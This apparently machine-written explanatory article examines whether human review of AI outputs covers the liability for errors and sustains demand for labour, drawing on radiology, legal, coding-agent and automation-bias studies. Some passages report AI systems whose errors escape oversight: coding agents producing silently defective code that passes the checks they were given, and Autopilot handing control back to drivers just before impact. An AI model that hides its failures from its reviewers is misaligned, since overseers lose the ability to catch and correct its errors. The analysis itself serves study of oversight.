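# Human review of AI work: whether it covers the liability for errors, and what it does to the demand for labour

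## What residual liability is and how a human reviewer is meant to cover it

Residual liability is the expected cost of harm from errors that remain in automated work, a cost that some person, firm or insurer must bear. Employers who give work to artificial intelligence (AI) often use human-in-the-loop review, in which a person examines each output and can change or reject it before it takes effect. Economists and technology executives cite this review as a reason to expect that people will keep their jobs in medicine, law, accounting and other fields where mistakes are expensive, since a person checks the AI's draft and answers for it. That expectation rests on separate claims about error, law and employment.

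### An example from radiology

Between November 2023 and April 2024, a group of radiologists at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago, wrote X-ray reports from AI drafts. The model drafted a full report within seconds from the images, an earlier scan and the reason for the examination. The radiologist then verified and edited the text, much as a senior doctor does with a trainee's report. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt et al., 2025) compared 11,980 of these readings with the same number from before the radiologists had the model. Average documentation time fell from 189 seconds to 160. Colleagues who scored a sample of 800 reports, without knowing which had begun as AI drafts, found no difference in accuracy.

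The radiologists edited a median of 31 words for every 100 in the draft for chest reports, and 63 for other parts of the body. Much of this editing may have been for style, but some drafts had errors that could hurt a patient. Among 97,651 X-rays, 33 showed an unexpected pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse) that led the radiologist to alert the treating team. In nine of the 33, the AI draft reported no significant pneumothorax. These were mostly hard cases, since in eight of the nine the radiologist's own report called the finding small, suspected or uncertain.

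Suppose an AI draft contains an error, the radiologist misses it, and the patient is harmed. The patient bears the cost if nobody compensates her; otherwise it falls on the radiologist, the hospital, the software's maker or an insurer. Before anyone is hurt, the cost can be expressed as an expected value. The error rate, p, is the share of AI outputs that contain a harmful error before review. The detection rate, d, is the share of those errors that the reviewer finds and corrects. With invented figures, if one draft in 1,000 contained such an error and the average error cost $200,000, the expected cost would be $200 per draft. A reviewer who corrected 80 per cent of the errors would reduce that to $40, which would remain after the doctor signed. The reviewer may also add harm through false alarms, which are correct outputs that he wrongly changes or rejects.

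*Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) distinguishes these losses from ordinary software risks such as downtime and security breaches, because the harm comes from the decision itself, as when a system classifies a cancer as healthy tissue. A firm comparing an AI system with an employee therefore has to consider more than the price of each. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models the choice as a comparison of risk-adjusted costs, so a system with a low price can cost more overall if its failures are bad enough.

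Northwestern built its own model, so it is both the developer (the party that builds and supplies the AI system) and the operator (the party that uses the system in its work). More often, the developer and operator are separate firms with a contract between them. For example, Harrison.ai develops software that drafts radiology reports for other organisations to use. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave that software a breakthrough designation, which is meant to speed up its path to market, but the agency has not yet cleared it for sale. In its announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company promises that the radiologist will review, edit and approve every report.

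If the injured patient sues for negligence, she must show a lack of due care, for example that the radiologist signed without looking at the images. Under strict liability she does not have to show fault, but she may still have to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused her injury.

Labour demand is the number of hours of human work that employers want to buy at a given wage, and the labour share of a task is the part of its cost that is paid to people. The two can move in different directions. Saving radiologists 29 seconds a report reduces the hours needed for a fixed number of reports, but if quicker reports lead doctors to order more X-rays, the hospital may want as many hours as before. If software fees grow to half the cost of a report, labour's share falls to half, even if the department has dismissed nobody.

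### Three functions of a review

A radiologist's signature can mean that she caught the error and prevented the harm. It can shift the legal duty to pay, because the hospital or the developer can point to a doctor who approved the report. It can also satisfy a rule that requires a human, regardless of what she did. People who say a reviewer "covers" the liability tend to treat these three effects as one, but in practice a signature can easily have one without the others.

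Human review at Michigan's unemployment agency may have prevented some errors, but it did not change who paid for the rest. The agency's automated system, MIDAS, accused benefit claimants of fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law places people in automated decisions, reports that 93 per cent of the accusations were wrong when the system had acted alone, against 44 per cent when a person had reviewed them. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so review may not account for the whole gap. Even if it does, the state still had to answer for the remaining errors. It reversed about 44,000 fraud findings and refunded $21 million.

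A reviewer who spots every AI error may still not remove them all, because she has to redo the work herself and can also fail at it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes this in a mathematical model of a worker who can delegate a task and check the result. In its example, the AI succeeds at 65 per cent of tasks and the worker at 75 per cent. If she caught all of the AI's failures and redid those tasks, about 9 per cent of all tasks would still fail.

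Liability can shift to a person who has no chance to prevent the error. US safety regulators found 16 cases in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control of the car less than one second before the first impact. A driver can do little in that time, but is an obvious person to blame because they are formally in control. Crootof and colleagues raise the possibility that Tesla intended this. Liability can also shift when there is no human reviewer. Digital Diagnostics sells IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes without a physician reading the image. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, the company's contract says it will reimburse the clinic for damages caused by a wrong classification, provided that the clinic followed the FDA label, which requires good-quality images and adult patients with no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease.

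*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) gives company accounts as an example of work where the rules require a human. AI can draft the figures, but only a chartered accountant can certify them, so even a bookkeeper who found every mistake in the draft could not sign it off. A chartered accountant who signs without reading meets the requirement and risks a professional penalty, but prevents no errors. Sometimes the reviewer doesn't face even that risk. After a lawsuit, Michigan promised to involve a person in every fraud determination. A caseworker who clicked through the accusations without reading them would arguably have kept the letter of that promise, but the errors would remain, and so would the state's duty to refund.

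Nominal review is review that formally takes place but is too quick, or carries too little authority, to change outcomes. Some lawmakers have tried to exclude it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not just be present.

Crootof and colleagues count nine roles for a person who is kept involved. Besides correcting errors and taking responsibility, a human may take over when the system breaks down, give reasons for a decision, show respect to the person it affects, slow the process down, help users deal with the machine, or serve as proof that somebody has acted on the risk. The ninth, the "warm body" role, is to preserve the human's job. The argument from residual liability makes a stronger claim, that employers will want the reviewer even if nobody sets out to protect her job, because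 she reduces a cost or takes one on.

### Approving, monitoring and sampling

The Northwestern radiologists approved each output before it took effect, whereas a driver who supervises Autopilot watches a system that acts by default and steps in when something looks wrong. Writers often call the driver's role being "on the loop", and reserve "off the loop" for systems that no human oversees. Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop as anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm, which includes people who only monitor. They do not require that the person be effective, since the law often puts people in these positions without giving them the means to succeed.

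A third arrangement is to review a sample of finished work. The colleagues who scored 800 Northwestern reports did this, although for research. Sampling can help estimate the error rate and show where the system or its users make mistakes, but it happens too late to protect a patient whose report was wrong, unless someone calls her back.

The choice matters for employment because the three arrangements use labour differently. Approval takes time for every output, so the hours grow with the volume of work. Monitoring takes time for as long as the system runs, but one person may be able to watch several systems. With sampling, the number of outputs reviewed need not double when output doubles. An operator can also have some outputs approved and release the rest unseen. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, reports that a European certification of September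 2026 lets Vara's software report normal breast screens with no direct review by a radiologist. Technology executives who promise that there will always be humans in the loop could mean any of these arrangements. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) described the identity of these humans and the nature of the loop as still undecided.

### The argument that people will stay employed

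Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has predicted that AI will eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The economist Luis Garicano replied in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* that firms buy whole jobs rather than isolated tasks, and that part of what they buy is someone who bears the consequences. His case also rests on coordination, trust and authority inside firms. The part that concerns liability, put as strongly as possible, runs like this:

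1. AI systems go on making errors, and in some work those errors do serious harm.
2. Someone has to answer for the harm.
3. An AI system cannot be that someone, because nobody can sue it or take away its licence.
4. So a person has to check the work and stand behind it, and employers go on paying people to do so.

There are good reasons to think errors will persist. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that a system that generates answers probabilistically cannot reduce its chance of error to zero in fields where losses are high. *No Last Mile* (2026) adds that a model's abilities lose value as new kinds of case appear and standards change, so somebody has to keep evaluating. But these errors may be too rare or cost too little to justify paying a reviewer. Whether a review prevents more harm than it costs depends on how many errors reviewers catch and whether they stay attentive when errors are few.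 Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, affects both.

It is easy to see that someone must answer for harm when the responsible party did not check the work. The Law Gazette describes a case in which a junior associate at the law firm Pinsent Masons submitted AI-generated citations to an English court, then answered the judge's query with an inaccurate explanation that was also AI-generated. The firm apologised and reported itself to the solicitors' regulator. It is harder to settle who pays once a person has checked and approved the output, and whether liability rules and insurance then give the operator a reason to buy more review or less.

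Silicon Continent notes that company registries, professional licensing and courts that can compel testimony took centuries to build, and that nothing equivalent exists for AI systems. Garicano grants that it could in principle. A more immediate difficulty for the argument is that the companies that develop and operate AI can already be sued. AI's lack of legal standing shows that some person or company must take responsibility for the work. Whether an employee must examine each output depends on what statutes and professional rules require, and on what would satisfy them.

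The step to employment is the longest. One obvious objection is that a second AI could do the checking, to which *Flow-by-Flow* answers that somebody would have to verify the second AI as well, and that the sequence ends with an accountable person. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, puts the conclusion into a formula. Split an occupation into execution, which produces a first version of the work, and evaluation, which judges whether that version is fit for use. Human labour per unit of output is then

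H = e × s + (1 − e) × r

where e is the share of tasks that are execution, s is the human labour that each of them still takes, and r is the retained review share, the fraction of checking work that people still do however capable AI becomes. Take e = 0.6 and r = 0.5, values that Gan uses for illustration. With s at 1, H is 0.8. If AI takes over all the execution, s falls to zero and H to 0.2, so a quarter of the original labour survives, and no improvement in AI can remove it.

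This argument depends on r being above zero. Gan assumes it is, on the grounds that people cannot fully delegate certification, liability and the ownership of a judgment. The formula also holds output fixed. It does not establish how large r is in any occupation, how total hours and labour's share of cost would change as output grows, or whether jobs that require a human check have held up better than others.

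It also doesn't guarantee that competent people will be available to fill the posts. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) accept much of the argument, and expect verification and the willingness to underwrite an outcome to become the scarce and valuable part of production. But they call the human-in-the-loop arrangement unstable, because experts learn to judge work by first doing routine work, which AI takes from juniors.

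## When a human check costs less than the errors it prevents

Unless a rule requires a reviewer, an employer has reason to pay for one only if the check saves more than it costs. Take a single AI output, and let L be the average loss from an error that nobody catches. Without review, the expected cost of the output is pL, the error rate times the loss. With review it is

p(1 − d)L + c + (1 − p)fk

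The first term is the harm from errors that the reviewer misses, and c is the cost of checking. In the last term, f is the rate of false alarms among correct outputs, and k is the cost of each one. Review therefore pays when

pdL > c + (1 − p)fk

This leaves out the cost of correcting a caught error, which is rarely zero. If each correction costs R, catching an error saves L − R instead of L.

Suppose 2 per cent of an AI's drafts contain an error that costs $5,000. A reviewer who charges $30 a draft catches 60 per cent of these errors but spoils 1 per cent of the correct drafts, at a cost of $200 each. The table gives the expected cost per draft on these invented figures, both for this AI and for a better one with an error rate of 0.5 per cent.

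| Error rate | Review | Harm that remains | Checking and false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 2% | Every draft | $40 | $32 | $72 |
| 0.5% | None | $25 | $0 | $25 |
| 0.5% | Every draft | $10 | $32 | $42 |

With the weaker AI, the reviewer saves a net $28 a draft, but $40 of expected harm remains and somebody still has to bear it. With the better AI, the same review costs $17 a draft more than it saves. The loss per error at which review breaks even rises from about $2,660 to about $10,660, so as AI improves, review pays for itself only on work where mistakes are more expensive.

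A better AI can also increase the harm that reaches customers. If an error causes a loss of $5,000, review costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below about 1.07 per cent. An operator whose AI improves from 2 per cent to 1 per cent would therefore drop the reviewer. Its total cost would fall from $72 to $50 a draft, but the harm would rise from $40 to $50. This assumes that the operator pays for the harm. If customers bear part of it without compensation, the operator's own L is smaller and it will drop the reviewer at a higher error rate.

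### What checking costs in practice

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, gives one estimate of c for professional work. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations set tasks from their own jobs, and others compared AI and human versions without being told which was which. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, an expert took an average of 404 minutes per task, which would cost $361 at median wages. Reviewing an AI's version took 109 minutes and cost $86, about a quarter as much.

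The expert also has to deal with work that fails the review. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that she then does the task from scratch, so her expected time is

model time + review time + (1 − w) × time to do the task

where w is the share of AI versions that graders preferred to the human one. GPT-5 won 39 per cent of the time and took about four and a half minutes a task. That makes about 360 minutes in all, which is 1.12 times faster than working unaided. Without review or repairs, the figure would have been 90 times. Since a review takes 27 per cent as long as the task, an AI has to win at least that often before trying it saves any time. GPT-4o won 12.5 per cent of the time and would have slowed the expert down.

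These are 2025 models, and current ones would presumably pass more often. But Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that review time limits the speedup even if every output passes. An expert who spends 109 minutes checking work that would have taken her 404 minutes to do can work at most 3.7 times faster, unless the review gets quicker. The exact limit is uncertain, because the experts estimated their own task times and the 109 minutes is how long graders took in a study, which may not match review time at work.

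GDPval's calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches every error, and it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. When other experts re-examined the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated roughly 3 per cent of its failures as catastrophic, which is under 2 per cent of all its work. If each review cost $86 and the reviewer caught 60 per cent of these failures, the average catastrophe would have to cost about $8,000 to justify the review on that ground alone. The paper's examples of catastrophes include a wrong diagnosis, which could easily cost more than that, and insulting a customer, which usually would not.

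Researchers have also timed people who extract data from medical papers. In a pilot reported in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers took 83.3 seconds an item when checking AI output and 113.9 seconds without it, and were slightly more accurate with it. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* describes a model that took 26.6 seconds a paper. With human review, extraction took just under 14 minutes, which was 22 minutes less than by hand. A randomised trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, found that extraction took 27.5 minutes with AI and 34.5 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

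On these figures, checking took between 40 and 80 per cent of the time needed to do the work. The task suits review because the checker can compare each figure with its source paper. The Northwestern radiologists had to study the image even with a draft, and saved only 15 per cent of their documentation time.

### How hard a worker chooses to check

So far the cost of checking and the detection rate have been fixed, but both depend on how long the reviewer chooses to look. Lijo models this as a search. The chance of having found an error rises quickly at first and then levels off, as it would for someone scanning a page with no idea where the error is. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average and fixing it takes ten, while an error that gets through takes ten hours to undo. A worker who wants to minimise the total expected time, including time spent undoing missed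 errors, checks until the chance that the draft has an error she hasn't found falls to about 0.85 per cent. If the AI's error rate is below that to begin with, she doesn't check at all.

She checks for about 12 minutes when the AI errs in 10 per cent of drafts, and for about four when it errs in 2 per cent. In both cases 0.85 per cent of her finished drafts contain an error, so the better AI makes her quicker without making her work more reliable. The match in error rates depends on the exact shape of the search curve, and Lijo found that it does not hold for other plausible shapes.

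For any shape, a worker who underestimates the AI's error rate will never check more, or miss fewer errors, than one who knows it. In the example, a worker who underestimates a high error rate tenfold saves about 12 minutes on each draft, but the overall loss is 33.5 minutes once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer, which may not behave as people do. The reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs when the prompt gave the drafter's error rate as 3 per cent, and in none when it gave the true rate of 30 per cent.

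The worker in Lijo's model counts the full cost of her mistakes, even if somebody else has to fix them. Huang and colleagues separate her interests from her employer's. Their worker chooses whether to delegate a task and how much effort to put into checking it. A detection function gives her chance of catching an AI error at each level of effort. The chance is zero with no effort, and each further bit of effort adds less than the one before. The cost of checking is convex, meaning it rises faster as she puts in more effort, because she finds the obvious errors first and may have to redo a calculation or consult a specialist to find the rest. In this model, redoing a failed task also takes her effort.

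These curves are smooth, but they produce sudden changes in behaviour. For a given amount of checking, each task the worker delegates brings her the same gain or loss, so she does best to delegate either everything or nothing. In the paper's illustration, she succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent, and a success is worth 14 units more to her than a failure. Doing a task herself is therefore worth an extra 1.4 units, so she delegates if it takes her 1.5 units of effort and does it herself if it takes 1.3. If two workers differ only by that much, and both are too poor at checking for it to be worthwhile, their success rates are 65 and 75 per cent.

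Workers who are better at checking delegate tasks and check the results, and the switch to this pattern can be just as abrupt. With the same figures, consider a worker who needs 1.15 units of effort to do a task. Once her skill at checking passes a certain point, she switches from doing everything herself to delegating everything and checking it with about two-thirds of the maximum effort. Her success rate drops from 75 per cent to about 72, but at that point the effort she saves makes up for the drop.

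In the illustration, success is worth 26 units more to the worker's employer than failure, and the employer counts only 30 per cent of her effort against that gain. The worker makes all the effort of checking but receives only part of the benefit, so she stops while the employer would still gain from more checking. This can happen even if she isn't lazy and doesn't trust the machine too much. Employers can respond by paying for checking that they can observe.

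A better AI does not necessarily help the employer either. If the AI's success rate rose from 65 to 70 per cent, doing a task by hand would be worth only 0.7 units more to the worker than handing it over unchecked. Some weak checkers who had been doing the work themselves would then hand it over, and their success rate would fall from 75 to 70 per cent.

Huang and colleagues fit their model to real data only as an illustration, using one clinician who diagnosed 38 cases with and without an AI. With the AI, the clinician spent about a third less time per case and got 15 cases entirely right, compared with 17 without it. The AI alone got 14 entirely right. The two-case drop is too small to establish that quality fell, but there is no sign that the clinician's checking added much.

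### Sending only doubtful items to a person

An operator can also have people review only some outputs. Suppose the 2 per cent error rate in the first example is an average across two kinds of draft. One draft in ten is difficult and has an error rate of 15.5 per cent, while the rest have an error rate of 0.5 per cent. If the operator can tell them apart, it should send only the difficult ones to the reviewer. The expected cost falls from $72 a draft when she reviews everything to about $57, even though expected harm rises from $40 to about $54. The reviewer loses nine-tenths of her work. So errors serious enough to justify a reviewer may justify far fewer hours of review than checking every output would take.

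This depends on knowing which outputs are doubtful. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents' stated confidence could identify them. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. The agents audited patient records, answering questions such as whether a patient had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated how confident they were in each answer. Answers below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician. The researchers chose a threshold for each of 16 systems using 375 cases, then tested it on another 375.

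Two AI systems with almost the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was 72.8 per cent accurate and Claude Sonnet 5 was 72.5 per cent accurate. To qualify at a reliability of 76 per cent, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2 per cent of cases, about a third more than the 29.6 per cent Sonnet 5 needed. Sonnet 5's confidence was also a better guide to its mistakes. Given one right and one wrong answer, it was more confident in the right one about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 50 per cent for guessing.

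No clinician reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90 per cent of the cases sent to a person would end with the right answer. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if the true figure were 68 per cent, but GPT-5.4 would need just over 80 per cent, so the result depends on how often human reviewers are right.

The percentages also depend partly on where the thresholds happened to fall. AI systems tend to state their confidence in a few round numbers, so the operator can choose to review only certain shares of cases. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide. Yet Qwen needed review of 61.9 per cent of cases, against 33.9 per cent for MiniMax, because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. Gemini-3.1-Pro stated only five levels of confidence and could qualify only if a person reviewed every case.

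A reliability of 76 per cent would be low for many medical decisions. At a target of 85 per cent, every system needed a person to review more than 90 per cent of cases, largely because of the researchers' assumptions. They added a safety margin of five points when they chose each threshold, which raised the effective target to 90 per cent, the same reliability they assumed for human review. With better reviewers, or an AI that was more accurate on the cases it kept, selective review could save labour at higher targets too.

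Selective review also misses errors that raise no warning. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs by AI agents on long tasks. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but an agent or tool flagged a problem in only 31 per cent. If people had reviewed only the flagged runs, they would have missed most of these failures.

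### Paying for a more accurate AI instead

An operator can also spend money on reducing the error rate. In the first example, the AI with a 0.5 per cent error rate and no reviewer costs $25 a draft, while the weaker AI with a reviewer costs $72. The operator would save money by switching as long as the better AI's price per draft was less than $47 higher.

Developers may not be able to supply near-perfect accuracy at a price firms would pay. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, argue that each further gain in accuracy takes disproportionately more data and computing, and that going from good to near-perfect can cost orders of magnitude more than getting to good. A firm will therefore often do best to automate part of a task and leave the rest to people, though the remaining work may not be checking. They estimate that a single firm would find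 it worthwhile to automate about 11 per cent of the labour cost of tasks exposed to computer vision. The share rises sharply if one developer can spread the cost over every firm that has the same task. Cost is therefore less of an obstacle for general-purpose models, whose developers sell to many firms at once.

An operator has to review drafts to find out whether the error rate is low enough to drop the reviewer. In the example, where review costs more than the errors it prevents once the error rate is below 1.07 per cent, the operator would need to check about 280 drafts without finding an error to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below that point. Lijo gives a case in which this counting would have saved money. An AI reviewer checked every line of 20 financial briefs and corrected nothing, at 2.2 times the cost of having a stronger model write the briefs alone. The drafting model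 had made no errors in 140 briefs, and at the stakes Lijo had set, about 67 error-free briefs would have been enough to justify ending the checks. But the evidence can go out of date. Chatrath and colleagues call for a fresh test whenever the AI, its tools or the mix of cases changes materially.

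## How often reviewers catch AI errors

The reviewer in the invented example caught 60 per cent of the AI's errors and spoiled 1 per cent of its correct drafts. In experiments, real people have caught about 20 to 65 per cent of the errors researchers showed them, and several groups wrongly rejected or changed at least 10 per cent of the correct outputs. These rates don't carry over directly to a workplace, because most of the experiments contain far more errors than a reviewer would normally see, and many use simulated systems or models that are now old. The experiments are more useful for working out why people miss errors.

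Psychologists who study automation distinguish two kinds of error. A person makes a commission error by going along with a wrong output, as when a radiologist signs a draft report that describes a non-existent fracture. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the machine did not point it out, as when the draft leaves out a pneumothorax and the radiologist signs it. She would catch the false fracture by checking each sentence of the draft against the image, but she can find the pneumothorax only by reading the whole image herself.

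### Silent and misleading aids in the cockpit

In the best-known early experiment, published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick put 80 students in a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions, and the other half relied on their instruments. The researchers told the students with the aid that the instruments were always right but the aid might not be. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), these students missed 41 per cent of the events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 3 per cent of the same events for students without the aid.

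*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives counts that match these percentages. Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them, and students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For another six events, the aid recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, or 65 per cent of the time. Students with the aid therefore caught 59 per cent of the omissions and 35 per cent of the wrong recommendations.

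The students thought the aid was less reliable than it was, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. The aid made them much worse at catching its failures, but they still scored better overall than the students without it, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7, because it helped them with the 88 events that it handled correctly.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a false message warned of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would accompany a real fire, but virtually all shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

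A second reviewer does not necessarily help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong recommendations. If two reviewers each caught 60 per cent of errors and their misses were independent, together they would catch 84 per cent, but two people who share an automated aid may well miss the same things. Training the participants about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong recommendations, but no less likely to miss unannounced events.

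*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises two later reviews that looked beyond aviation. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military, and explained both kinds of error by how people divide their attention. Goddard and colleagues (2012) reviewed research on systems that advise doctors, and found that relying too much on the advice could lead doctors to adopt wrong judgments.

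### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The lowest detection rates come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious an image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 20 per cent of the time, moderately experienced ones 25 per cent and very experienced ones 45 per cent.

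When the suggestion was right, all three groups gave a different rating for 18 to 20 per cent of the images. Experience more than doubled the detection rate but barely changed the rate of false alarms. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with 20 radiology residents, also found that residents with more training were much less prone to automation bias.

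Reviewers with general training in AI still miss its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent in the other group.

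Those averages cover all six cases, but they imply a rough detection rate. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the whole gap comes from the other three, where the physicians who received errors were right about 62 per cent of the time. That figure probably overstates how often they caught errors, because about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and the rest did not see the bad advice.

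A third experiment helps explain the misses because it recorded what each doctor thought before seeing the AI's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they answered alone, then saw the answer and cited sources of an AI system called CORA, and could revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

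According to the published counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physician's final answer was right in 31 of those 92, a detection rate of 34 per cent. CORA was right in the other 644, and the physician's final answer was wrong in 67 of them, a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent.

Of the 92 decisions in which CORA was wrong, the physician had also been wrong alone in 44, and none of those ended with the right answer. In the other 48 the physician had started with the right answer, and dropped it in 17. The detection rate is therefore the product of two shares:

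d = (AI errors on which the reviewer was right alone) × (those on which she kept her answer)

d = 48/92 × 31/48 = 0.52 × 0.65 = 0.34

Most of the missed errors came from physicians who did not have the right answer to begin with. Even if no physician had given up a right answer, the detection rate would have been only 52 per cent. Measures against automation bias can help reviewers keep a right answer, but whether they have one depends on how much they know and on whether they also get wrong the questions that the AI gets wrong.

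The second share depended heavily on CORA's citations. The physician kept her own right answer in 8 of 23 cases when she judged that at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer, and in 23 of 25 when no source seemed to support it. Chanda and colleagues did not assign convincing and unconvincing citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. But a reviewer who checks only whether a source appears to agree with the AI can be misled.

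Some studies of automation bias report much lower figures, often because they use a different denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25 per cent of a tissue sample. In 38 of 560 assessments, they moved from the right side of that threshold to the wrong side after seeing an AI's estimate. The study reports this as a 7 per cent rate of automation bias, but the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The experts also made 29 changes in the right direction, so the advice did slightly more harm than good at the threshold. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors larger.

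The denominator matters even more when the AI is accurate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which a model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Adopting the wrong prediction did harm in 12 of those 120. That is 0.2 per cent of all observations but 10 per cent of those in which the model was wrong. The 0.2 per cent figure is a better guide to how much harm automation bias did in the trial, while the 10 per cent figure is a better guide to how well pathologists would resist a worse model. Neither is a detection rate, because pathologists may have been wrong about some of the other 108 observations without the model's influence.

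### People who oversee AI agents

Programmers might be expected to catch more errors because they can run code as well as read it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew Python each worked with a coding agent on six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. Participants were told in the instructions that those checks covered only basic functions. They could inspect the code, run their own examples, question the agent and edit the result.

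The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, a detection rate of 39 per cent. The rate varied from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, so the average depends heavily on the choice of defects. Beginners detected 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

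Few of the misses came from people who did no checking. Dissanayake and colleagues traced the 43 unresolved defects through each participant's actions:

- In six cases, the participant relied on the supplied checks alone.
- In 23, the participant did something more, but only something generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code.
- In five, the participant tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect.
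- In five, a test exposed the defect but the participant misread the result.
- In four, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

In one task, the agent was asked for code to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this defect. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, since the balance should be zero. Nothing on the screen suggested that test, so participants had to think of it themselves, much as people had to notice the events that the cockpit aid failed to announce.

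Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five on 34 of the 43 defects they missed, so an employer can't find the weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are. Time was a better guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time may have gone into the repair itself.

Participants fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51 per cent in the second. Seeing their first-round results before the second round may have helped, and so may practice. Seeing the checks fail on a task seemed to help only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after such a task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, though those 11 cases involved only six people.

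Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that outside the laboratory, too, some developers who oversee software agents treat passed tests as a guarantee that the code is correct, partly because code written by an agent is hard to review.

If the AI also writes the tests, the person has to judge those too. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 86 Python programmers judged short statements of what a function's result should satisfy. Older OpenAI models had written the statements, and half were wrong. The programmers recognised 49 per cent of the wrong statements and rejected 26 per cent of the right ones, with about the same confidence in both cases. Comments explaining the statements did not help overall. Poor comments lowered accuracy compared with good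 ones, and raised confidence compared with no comment.

A false-alarm rate of 26 per cent would be a serious problem where errors are rare. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 such statements and 20 are wrong. Programmers with these rates would catch about 10 of the 20 errors and reject about 255 of the 980 correct statements, so somebody would have to recheck about 26 correct statements for each error caught. Programmers who expected few errors would probably reject fewer statements, but they might then catch fewer errors too.

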